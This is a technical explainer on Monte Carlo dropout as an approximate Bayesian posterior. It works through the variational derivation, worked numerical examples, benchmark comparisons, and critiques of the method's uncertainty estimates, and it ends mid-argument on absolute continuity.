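# Monte Carlo dropout as an approximate Bayesian posterior, and the limits of its uncertainty estimates

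## Background: uncertainty about a network's weights

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is a method for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. It works on networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. Networks normally run without dropout after training. With MC dropout, the user leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times, averages the outputs to get a prediction, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) named the method and argued that this average approximates the Bayesian prediction, which averages the network's outputs over all the weight settings that are plausible given the data.

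A classifier's output probabilities can be misleading as a measure of confidence, because they can be high even for inputs far from any training example. They come from the softmax function, which rescales the network's raw scores so that they are positive and add up to one. Gal and Ghahramani gave an example in which training fits one curve to the data, and far beyond the data that curve is so high that the softmax converts it into a probability of 1 for one class. Other curves would have fitted the data about as well but taken different values there, and the softmax of a single curve carries no information about them.

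### Prior, posterior and prediction

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. With one layer of hidden units it computes

$$\hat y = \sigma(xW_1 + b)\,W_2,$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Write $w$ for all the adjustable numbers together. Ordinary training searches for one value of $w$ that gives a small error on the training data $D$.

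The Bayesian approach replaces the one value with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each weight setting is before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if $w$ were the right setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

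To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each with its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

A model with one weight shows the whole procedure. The output is $wx$ plus measurement noise of variance 1, and the prior for $w$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The two observations are $y=1$ at $x=1$ and $y=2.5$ at $x=2$. In this model, precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes $x^2$, so the posterior precision is $1+1+4=6$ and the posterior variance is 1/6. The posterior mean is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by that precision, $(1+5)/6=1$. For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution is normal with mean $x$ and variance $1 + x^2/6$. The variance is about 1.17 at $x=1$ but 7 at $x=6$,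 because any error in $w$ is multiplied by $x$.

### Noise and ignorance

The 1 in that variance is measurement noise, which would remain even if we knew $w$ exactly. Uncertainty that more data cannot reduce is called aleatoric. The $x^2/6$ comes from not knowing $w$, and uncertainty that more data could reduce is called epistemic. If an experimenter made the same two measurements a hundred times each, the posterior precision would rise from 6 to 501, and the epistemic part of the variance at $x=6$ would fall from 6 to about 0.07, while the noise would stay at 1. Standard examples from outside toy models, given in the lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty*, are a sensor's measurement noise for aleatoric uncertainty and predictions far from the training data for epistemic uncertainty.

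The same variability can fall on either side of the line between the two, depending on the class of models and the input features, so Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. If half of the noise in the example came from unrecorded changes in room temperature, recording the temperature would let a model learn that half.

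For classification, the usual measures come from information theory. The entropy of a distribution over classes is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a 50/50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral, called the differential entropy, $h = -\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy$. It can be negative. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of length one half has $h = \log 0.5 = -0.69$, and $h$ goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks towards a point.

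Mutual information measures how much one quantity is expected to tell about another. For the label $y$ of an input $x$ and the weights $w$ it is

$$I(y; w\mid x, D) = H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big],$$

the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. Take two equally probable weight settings, one of which gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The averaged prediction is 50/50, with entropy 0.69, each single prediction has entropy 0.33, and the mutual information is about 0.37. If both settings had given 50/50, the averaged prediction would look identical and the mutual information would be zero.

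Mutual information is also the expected drop in the entropy of the weights after learning the label, so researchers use it to choose which examples to label next. When used this way, it is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). The formula above is convenient because it needs only predictions, not the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights. In the regression example, with differential entropy in place of entropy, the mutual information between the slope and a new measurement is $\tfrac12\log 7 \approx 0.97$ at $x=6$ and 0.08 at $x=1$. Researchers commonly treat mutual information as the epistemic share of the total entropy, although some don't accept that interpretation.

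### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

All of these quantities depend on the posterior, which nobody can write down for a real network. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the evidence, $p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$. This integral is easy with one weight and normal distributions, but it has no closed form for a network, because the weights pass through nonlinear functions. Approximating it on a grid with ten values per weight is also infeasible, since even a tiny network of 100 weights would need $10^{100}$ evaluations.

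The posterior also has a complicated shape. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, pointed out that a large enough network typically has many weight settings that fit the training data almost perfectly but make different predictions on new data. Many other settings are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) describes this kind of redundancy as a particular challenge for sampling.

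Sampling is nevertheless the most faithful option available. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They need only the numerator of Bayes' rule, so they don't have to compute the evidence. But they can take a lot of computation on a neural network. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses the gradient of the posterior, on a 20-layer image classifier with a training set of 40,960 small CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a gradient over the full training set. The three chains, each with 50 discarded and 240 retained samples, required more than 60 million passes through the data, which the team spread over 512 of Google's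 TPU chips.

Even this was not a complete success. The chains largely agreed about predictions, and a standard diagnostic found little difference between them for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images. But for some individual weights, the chains sampled different distributions. Izmailov and colleagues explicitly presented their sampler as a tool for studying posteriors, not as a practical method. More recent work on sampling is more encouraging, but *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which tested MCMC across several datasets and kinds of network, warns that a chain can look settled while very slow changes remain hidden. Uncertainty estimates for a network in everyday use require a method that takes far less computation.

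### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, set it out, the analyst first picks a family of manageable distributions over the weights and then looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big) = \int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\,dw.$$

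The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions it compares are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that it can also be infinite.

The unknown posterior appears inside this formula, which looks fatal. Substituting Bayes' rule for $p(w\mid D)$ and rearranging gives

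$$\log p(D) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so increasing the expression in braces reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The expression contains only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. It is called the evidence lower bound because the divergence cannot be negative, so the expression never exceeds $\log p(D)$. The expected log-likelihood favours weights that explain the data, and the KL term penalises distributions $q$ that are far from the prior.

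The regression example has a known posterior, so it is possible to check the bookkeeping. Its log evidence is −3.36. Let $q$ be a normal distribution with the correct mean of 1, and vary its standard deviation, whose correct value is 0.41:

| Standard deviation of $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | Lower bound | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (exact) | −2.38 | 0.98 | −3.36 | 0 |
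| 0.10 (about four times too narrow) | −1.99 | 2.31 | −4.30 | 0.94 |
| 1.67 (about four times too wide) | −8.91 | 0.88 | −9.79 | 6.43 |

In each row the bound and the KL to the posterior add up to −3.36. The last column also shows a bias that matters for uncertainty estimates, since a $q$ that is too narrow has a much smaller KL than one that is too wide by the same factor. The bias doesn't affect the optimum here, because the family contains the exact posterior and the optimum equals it. When the family is too simple to contain the posterior, the optimum tends to be too narrow, and Blei and colleagues say that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior variance for this reason.

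For neural networks, a common family gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of parameters to learn and adds considerable computation to both training and prediction. It also requires training a new network, even though the user may well already have one trained with dropout.

### Dropout as a regulariser

Dropout was originally designed to prevent overfitting, not to estimate uncertainty. A network overfits when it learns accidents of its training set that do not recur in new data. Hinton and colleagues described the technique in 2012, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues gave the full account in *Dropout* (2014). For each training example, each unit stays in the network with a fixed keep probability $p$ and otherwise outputs zero. (Other authors quote the dropout rate, $1-p$.) A mask, one random draw of zeros and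 ones, records which units stay. The training step then adjusts only the weights of this thinned network. Srivastava and colleagues typically used $p=0.5$ for hidden units and $p=0.8$ for inputs. They argue that dropout helps because no unit can rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so each has to learn something useful by itself.

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible masks, over a million for just 20 units. The thinned networks all share one set of weights, but there are too many to average their predictions. Srivastava and colleagues therefore kept every unit at test time and multiplied its outgoing weights by $p$, so that the next layer received the same input as it had on average during training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best comparable networks without dropout had an error of 1.60%. A dropout network reached 1.35%, and larger versions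 with some further changes reached 0.95%.

Srivastava and colleagues recognized that dropout resembled Bayesian averaging but distinguished between the two. Dropout weights all thinned networks equally, whereas Bayesian averaging, which they called "the more correct approach", weights each model by its prior and its fit to the data. They also compared the methods on a small genetics dataset where Bayesian networks were known to do well. A standard network scored 440 bits, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623, where higher is better.

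In another experiment they left dropout on at test time. They drew $k$ random masks for each MNIST test image and averaged the $k$ predictions. It took about 50 masks to match the error rate of a single pass with scaled weights, and the gain from using more was within one standard deviation. This improvement in accuracy hardly justified the extra computation. They compared only the error rate of the averaged predictions, and did not consider how much the 50 predictions for one image differed from each other.

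Gal and Ghahramani (2015) used dropout to approximate uncertainty about a network's weights. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, as the appendix to their paper shows. Each dropout mask therefore picks out one setting of the weights, and random masks amount to random draws from a distribution $q$ over weights. If $q$ is a reasonable variational approximation to the posterior, $T$ forward passes with dropout on give $T$ samples from an approximate predictive distribution. A network already trained with dropout needs no change or retraining, and the passes can run in parallel. The question is whether a few such passes can provide a sound estimate of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

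## How dropout training becomes variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani compare the dropout training loss with the variational objective for one particular family of distributions $q$. After a few approximations, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so training a dropout network also fits $q$ to a posterior.

### The distribution behind a dropout mask

For regression, dropout training minimises

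$$\mathcal L_{\text{dropout}} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac12\lVert y_n-\hat y_n\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\big(\lVert M_i\rVert^2+\lVert b_i\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $M_i$ and $b_i$ are the weight matrix and offsets of layer $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The output $\hat y_n$ for example $n$ depends on a random mask, which changes at every training step. The second sum is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

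The matrices $M_i$ are ordinary learned numbers, and a mask turns them into the weights for one pass:

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i).$$

Each mask entry $z_{ij}$ equals 1 with keep probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{diag}(z_i)$ is the matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it leaves column $j$ of $M_i$ alone if $z_{ij}=1$ and sets the column to zero if $z_{ij}=0$. (Inputs are column vectors in this notation, so a column holds the outgoing weights of one unit.) For example, the mask $(1,0)$ gives

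$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The distribution of these random matrices is $q$. Each column independently either keeps its learned values or is set to zero. With $p=0.8$, $q$ assigns probability 0.64 to the full matrix in the example, 0.16 to each of the two matrices with one zero column, and 0.04 to the zero matrix. Training adjusts only the $M_i$ and $b_i$. The user fixes the keep probabilities in advance, although *Concrete Dropout (2017)* describes a variant that learns them.

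### From the variational objective to the loss

A variational method also needs a likelihood and a prior. Gal and Ghahramani assume that $y$ equals the network's output plus normal noise of variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$. They call $l$ the prior length-scale. A small $l$ allows large weights, so the network's output can change quickly with the input.

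Maximising the evidence lower bound is the same as minimising its negative,

$$-\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

With normal noise, $-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$ is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert y_n-\hat y_n\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so the first term is an expected squared error. The expectation is over all possible masks, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate it by drawing one new mask for each data point at every step, as ordinary dropout training does. The estimate is noisy but unbiased (on average it equals the expectation), and gradient descent with suitable step sizes still converges to the same limit.

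The one-weight regression from the background section illustrates the replacement. The observations were $y=1$ at $x=1$ and $y=2.5$ at $x=2$, with a noise variance of 1. Suppose $w$ equals $m=1$ with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If the weight stays, half the squared error is 0 for the first observation and 0.125 for the second. If it drops out, these values are 0.5 and 3.125. The expected total is $0.1+0.725=0.825$. A training step draws a mask for each observation instead of computing this expectation. The sampled total is 0.125, 0.625, 3.125 or 3.625, with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and it averages 0.825.

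The KL term needs more work. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani first smear out each column's two possible positions. They replace them with two narrow normal distributions of standard deviation $s$, one centred on the learned column $m$ with probability $p$ and the other centred on zero with probability $1-p$. Even then the KL divergence from this mixture to the prior has no closed form. But if the two components hardly overlap, it is approximately the weighted sum of the components' own divergences, plus a constant. For a column with $K$ entries, the component centred on $m$ contributes

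$$\tfrac12\big(l^2\lVert m\rVert^2+K l^2s^2-K-K\log(l^2s^2)\big),$$

and the component centred on zero contributes the same expression without $l^2\lVert m\rVert^2$. Weighting the two by $p$ and $1-p$ leaves $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$ plus terms that don't contain $m$. So the scaling by $p$ arises because a dropped column sits at zero and costs nothing for its size.

Gal and Ghahramani discard the remaining terms, which do not affect the gradient with respect to $m$. They also keep $s$ at a tiny positive value, because the discarded terms grow without limit as $s$ goes to zero, leaving the KL term undefined for the exact zeros of real dropout.

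Adding up all the columns and dividing the whole objective by $\tau N$, which does not move its minimum as long as $\tau$ is fixed, gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac12\lVert y_n-\hat y_n\rVert^2+\sum_i\Big(\frac{p_i l^2}{2N\tau}\lVert M_i\rVert^2+\frac{l^2}{2N\tau}\lVert b_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

This is the dropout loss with a particular weight decay. Matching the coefficients of $\lVert M_i\rVert^2$ gives $\lambda=p\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, or

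$$\tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | precision of the noise in the outputs (1 over its variance) | the formula, or a search that then fixes $\lambda$ |
| $p$ | keep probability | the user's choice (software usually asks for $1-p$) |
| $l$ | prior length-scale; a weight's prior standard deviation is $1/l$ | the user's assumption about the function |
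| $N$ | number of training examples | the data |
| $\lambda$ | strength of the weight decay | the training settings |

In the one-weight example, $l=\tau=1$ and $N=2$, so $\lambda=0.8/4=0.2$. At $m=1$, the average dropout loss is $0.825/2+0.2=0.6125$. The variational objective without its constants is $0.825+0.4=1.225$, which is $\tau N=2$ times the dropout loss, as expected.

For classification, the softmax loss replaces the squared error, and $\tau$ is 1. For regression, some software minimises the mean squared error without the factor $\tfrac12$, and the same matching then gives $\tau=p\,l^2/(N\lambda)$, twice the value obtained with the factor.

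The match imposes conditions on the weight decay. The penalty on each weight matrix should be proportional to that matrix's keep probability $p$, while the penalty on the biases, which are never dropped, should omit the factor $p$. A network with $p=0.8$ for inputs, $p=0.5$ for hidden units and a single weight decay $\lambda$ still fits the scheme, but only if the prior differs between layers, with $l^2$ 1.6 times as large for the hidden units' weights as for the inputs'.

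The formula also can't determine both $l$ and $\tau$. For a network with $p=0.8$, $N=1000$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, setting $l=1$ gives $\tau=4$, a noise standard deviation of 0.5, while setting $l=0.1$ gives $\tau=0.04$, a noise standard deviation of 5. The weights and the training run are the same in both cases, so the user has to get either $l$ or $\tau$ from elsewhere.

### The link to Gaussian processes

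Gal and Ghahramani state their result in terms of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function fixes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The one they choose is

$$K(x,x')=\int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)\,\sigma(w^{\top}x'+b)\,dw\,db,$$

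the average product of a random hidden unit's outputs at the two inputs. If one replaces the integral with an average over finitely many random units, the process becomes a network with that many hidden units and normal priors on its weights. Feeding the output of one process into the next gives a deep Gaussian process and, by the same route, a deeper network.

Gal and Ghahramani claim that a network of any depth, with dropout before every weight layer, is "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. This involves two approximations, the finite number of units and the distribution $q$. The equivalence concerns what training optimises, but it does not guarantee that the network's uncertainty will resemble that of the process, because the argument does not limit how far the best available $q$ is from the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani also mention a shorter interpretation,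 in which dropout is variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, without the Gaussian process.

The link still matters in practice. The choice of nonlinearity corresponds to the choice of covariance function, so it acts as a prior assumption about how uncertainty behaves away from the data. The link also requires dropout before every weight layer, whereas many networks apply it only near the output. Gal and Ghahramani interpret the layers with dropout in such a network as Bayesian and the others as ordinary point estimates.

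### Making a prediction

Write $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ for the outputs of $T$ passes on an input $x$. For a single output the estimates of the predictive mean and variance are

$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t^2-\bar y^2.$$

The predictive variance is the variance across the $T$ passes plus the noise variance $1/\tau$. Without $1/\tau$, it measures only the uncertainty about the function and leaves out the noise in the next measurement. For a classifier, the user averages the softmax probabilities from the $T$ passes.

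A third estimate scores the prediction once the true output $y$ is known. Each pass defines a normal distribution around its own output with variance $1/\tau$, and the predictive density is approximately the average of these $T$ densities. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(y\mid x,D)\approx\log\sum_{t=1}^T\exp\Big(-\frac\tau2(y-\hat y_t)^2\Big)-\log T-\frac12\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\tau.$$

The first term is a log-sum-exp, which software usually evaluates by subtracting the largest exponent so that the sum does not underflow to zero. The average of this score over held-out data is the test log-likelihood, and higher values are better. When $T$ is small, the estimate is slightly too low on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to be lower than the logarithm of the true average.

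Suppose five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.9 and 2.1, and $\tau=4$. Their mean is 2.2, and their squared deviations sum to 0.94, so their variance is $0.94/5=0.188$. Adding $1/\tau=0.25$ gives a predictive variance of 0.438, or a standard deviation of 0.66. The variance across passes is 43% of this total, which is the method's estimate of the epistemic share.

If the true output is 3.0, the five exponentials are 0.135, 0.487, 0.020, 0.980 and 0.198. Their sum is 1.820, and the score is $0.60-1.61-0.92+0.69=-1.24$. A prediction with the same mean but only the noise variance would score $-1.51$. The extra spread across the five passes improves the score only when the error is large enough. If the true output were exactly 2.2, the predicted mean, the five passes would score $-0.53$ and the noise alone $-0.23$.

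Gal and Ghahramani expect the predictive distribution to have many peaks because each column of weights has two possible positions, and they say that their estimates of its mean and variance "only give a glimpse into its properties".

### The first demonstrations

Gal and Ghahramani first tested MC dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, but none of the networks continued the seasonal cycle when extrapolating. At a point far beyond the data, standard dropout predicted a clearly wrong value and gave no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout was also wrong there, but its predictions varied widely between passes, and a Gaussian process with a standard covariance function was similarly uncertain. They used 1,000 passes for the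 plots but found that ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

The spread grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, whose output rises without limit. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the uncertainty stayed bounded however far the input moved from the data. Gal and Ghahramani expected this, since the two nonlinearities correspond to different covariance functions. So with the same method and the same data, the uncertainty may or may not reveal that an input is far from the data, depending on the choice of nonlinearity, which people usually make for other reasons. Gal and Ghahramani also tried dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 with the tanh networks and found almost identical uncertainty by the end of training, but they observed this on one small dataset and didn't report a measurement of the difference.

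Gal and Ghahramani tested interpolation on a second curve, a reconstruction of the sun's irradiance with sections cut out. Both MC dropout and the Gaussian process filled the gaps well and became less certain inside them, but the dropout network was overconfident and the Gaussian process's intervals were too wide. Gal and Ghahramani attributed the overconfidence to variational inference's bias towards narrow distributions. They added that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated, meaning that its size need not match the frequency or size of errors, and its scale can differ between datasets. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other points have values between 0.2 and 2, but low if they have values between 10 and 15. They therefore suggested ranking a new point's uncertainty against the uncertainties on the training set.

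For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST digits, then tested it on twelve progressively rotated images of a 1. They ran 100 passes per image. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the middle images, the ranges of scores for different classes overlapped, and the softmax probability for a single class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They argued that a person should label such images. The network had dropout only before its last layer, so by their own account the passes varied one layer of weights and treated all the others as known. A test on a single rotated digit also doesn't show how often a wide spread coincides with an error in general, or how many errors occur with a narrow spread.

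The reinforcement-learning experiment was the only one in which the uncertainty guided decisions. A simulated agent with nine simple eyes moved around a flat world, earning reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. A network estimated the future reward of each of its five actions. The usual strategy, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani compared it with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of estimates and takes the action with the highest estimate in that set. With dropout, this requires one pass through the network with one random mask. After the initial random moves, Thompson sampling reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches, compared with 175 for epsilon-greedy.

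Two details weaken the comparison. The epsilon-greedy agent started with entirely random actions and gradually reduced their share over 200,000 steps, so part of its slow start came from that schedule. Thompson sampling also stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still drawing random masks when the epsilon-greedy agent had largely stopped exploring. An agent with a well-behaved posterior would explore less as it learned.

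### Ten regression datasets

For their main quantitative evidence, Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout on ten public regression datasets with two methods designed to estimate uncertainty. One was probabilistic backpropagation, which Hernández-Lobato and Adams published in 2015 along with the experimental set-up. The other was a variational method that Graves published in 2011. The networks were small, typically with one hidden layer of 50 units, and the dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data. For each dataset, an automatic search chose the $\tau$ with the highest log-likelihood on validation data, and the formula for $\tau$ then determined the weight decay.

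MC dropout had the highest test log-likelihood on all ten datasets. It also had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), or tied for it, on every dataset except Yacht Hydrodynamics, where probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) did better. The table leaves out two datasets on which the rounded errors of all three methods were equal.

| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, MC dropout | Log-likelihood, Graves | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, MC dropout | Log-likelihood, constant error bar |
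|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.51 |
| Concrete Strength | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 | −3.07 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.93 |
| Power Plant | 4.12 | 4.02 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.81 |
| Protein Structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.89 |
| Wine Quality Red | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
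| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.52 |
| Year Prediction | 8.88 | 8.85 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 | −3.60 |

The last column is calculated here from the errors reported in the paper. It gives the log-likelihood of a predictor that has the same RMSE as MC dropout but attaches a normal error bar of the same width to every input. With the best possible width, this log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\cdot\mathrm{RMSE}^2)$. MC dropout is within about 0.06 of this figure in every row, sometimes above it and sometimes below. The comparison is rough, because the published numbers are averages over splits and the constant width is chosen using the test errors. Still, it suggests that MC dropout's scores mostly reflect small errors and a well-chosen noise level. The scores show little sign that its error bars widened for inputs where its errors were larger.

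A control experiment by Gal and Ghahramani supports the same conclusion. They set the dropout rate to zero on Boston Housing, which makes all passes identical and leaves only the noise variance. That network had an RMSE of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, close to that of probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout improved the log-likelihood by 0.13, but it also reduced the RMSE, so not all of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates.

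Later reruns changed the numbers considerably. The original comparison had limited dropout's training time to roughly that of probabilistic backpropagation, and the networks had not converged. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, pointed out that researchers had claimed several newer methods beat MC dropout after comparing fully trained networks with these unconverged ones. They trained dropout networks for 4,000 passes through the data and chose $\tau$ and the dropout rate by a grid search on validation data. On the Energy Efficiency dataset, the log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.21 and the RMSE fell from 1.66 to 0.54. MC dropout then had the best log-likelihood of the compared methods on three of nine datasets.

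Other groups got worse results. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation (2020)* repeated the analysis with 10,000 passes and its own grid search, and reports −2.57 for Boston Housing, the same as probabilistic backpropagation in the original table. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression (2019)*, two versions of MC dropout scored −2.71 and −2.70. A variational method with an independent normal distribution for each weight scored −2.60 in the same comparison, and matched or beat both dropout versions on all nine datasets. MC dropout's original advantage of 0.11 over probabilistic backpropagation on Boston Housing is smaller than the spread in MC dropout's scores across studies, so it is weak evidence of which method approximates a posterior better.

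### Held-out likelihood and the posterior

Even a stable lead in log-likelihood would not settle that question. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that a higher expected log-likelihood means the predictive distribution is closer to the process that generates the data. The exact posterior may not give the closest predictive distribution, because it depends on the prior and the noise model. If these are wrong, an inaccurate approximation can predict better than the exact posterior.

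In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) fitted neural networks to data from a smooth cubic curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. They used a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference posterior, which was very uncertain inside the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation produced the same mean prediction with much less uncertainty. The true curve happened to pass close to that mean, so the overconfident approximation scored better (−0.25) than the reference (−0.42).

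The error can also go the other way. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise increased with $x$, using a model that assumed constant noise. They started from an accurate approximation to the posterior and widened it. The log-likelihood rose as the approximation got worse, because the excess spread made up for noise that the model had left out. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07 under the exact posterior, but −0.29 to 1.99 under the approximation with the highest log-likelihood. The second interval includes zero, so an analyst using it could not have concluded that there was a relationship.

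The same compensation can occur in MC dropout, because its predictive variance is the sum of two parts and the search over $\tau$ adjusts one of them to fit validation data. In the example with five passes, if the variance of the passes were halved to 0.094 and the noise variance raised to 0.344, the total would still be 0.438 and the score for an output of 3.0 would still be −1.24, but the epistemic share would fall from 43% to 21%. Random splits make the two parts even harder to tell apart, because the test points come from the same regions as the training points, while the epistemic part matters most for inputs outside those regions.

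## The weight distribution has no density

Test scores don't settle whether MC dropout approximates the posterior, so it helps to take the argument for that claim one premise at a time:

1. A forward pass with a random mask is a pass with weights drawn at random from a distribution $q$.
2. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior exists for every setting of the learned weights.
3. Dropout training searches for the setting with the smallest divergence.
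4. The resulting $q$ is close enough to the posterior for the spread of its predictions to show what the network does not know.

Premise 1 is true, because a mask sets columns of the weight matrices to zero. Premise 2 is false for dropout as people run it in practice, and premise 3 makes sense only with a different measure of closeness. Premise 4 mostly has to be tested by experiment, but the shape of $q$ already rules out some kinds of closeness.

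### One point for each mask

A network with $K$ droppable units has $2^K$ masks, so $q$ puts all its probability on at most $2^K$ points in weight space. A positive probability on a single point is called a point mass. A mask that keeps $k$ of the units has probability $p^k(1-p)^{K-k}$.

The learned weights fix the positions of all these points at once. If two weights drop out separately and have learned values 2 and 3, the four points are (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), the corners of a rectangle. If training changes the 3 to a 4, two of the points move together. Four independent points would have eight adjustable coordinates, but dropout has only two adjustable values here. If the posterior had peaks at (2, 3) and (−2, −3), no choice of learned weights would put a point at each peak.

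Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call this pattern a design artefact. They note that $q$ has many peaks even when the exact posterior has only one, and that the data don't determine the number of peaks. $q$ also depends on the user's choice of $p$. At $p=1$ all the probability is on the learned weights, as in an ordinary trained network, and at $p=0$ it is all at the origin.

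In the one-weight regression from the earlier sections, the exact posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/6. Dropout training with $p=0.8$ and the same prior gives $m=1$, so $q$ puts probability 0.8 on 1 and 0.2 on 0. The exact posterior puts only about 1% of its probability between −0.1 and 0.1.

### Why the KL divergence does not exist

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio between two distributions. The ratio exists only if $q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the other distribution, meaning that any set of weights with probability zero under the other distribution also has probability zero under $q$.

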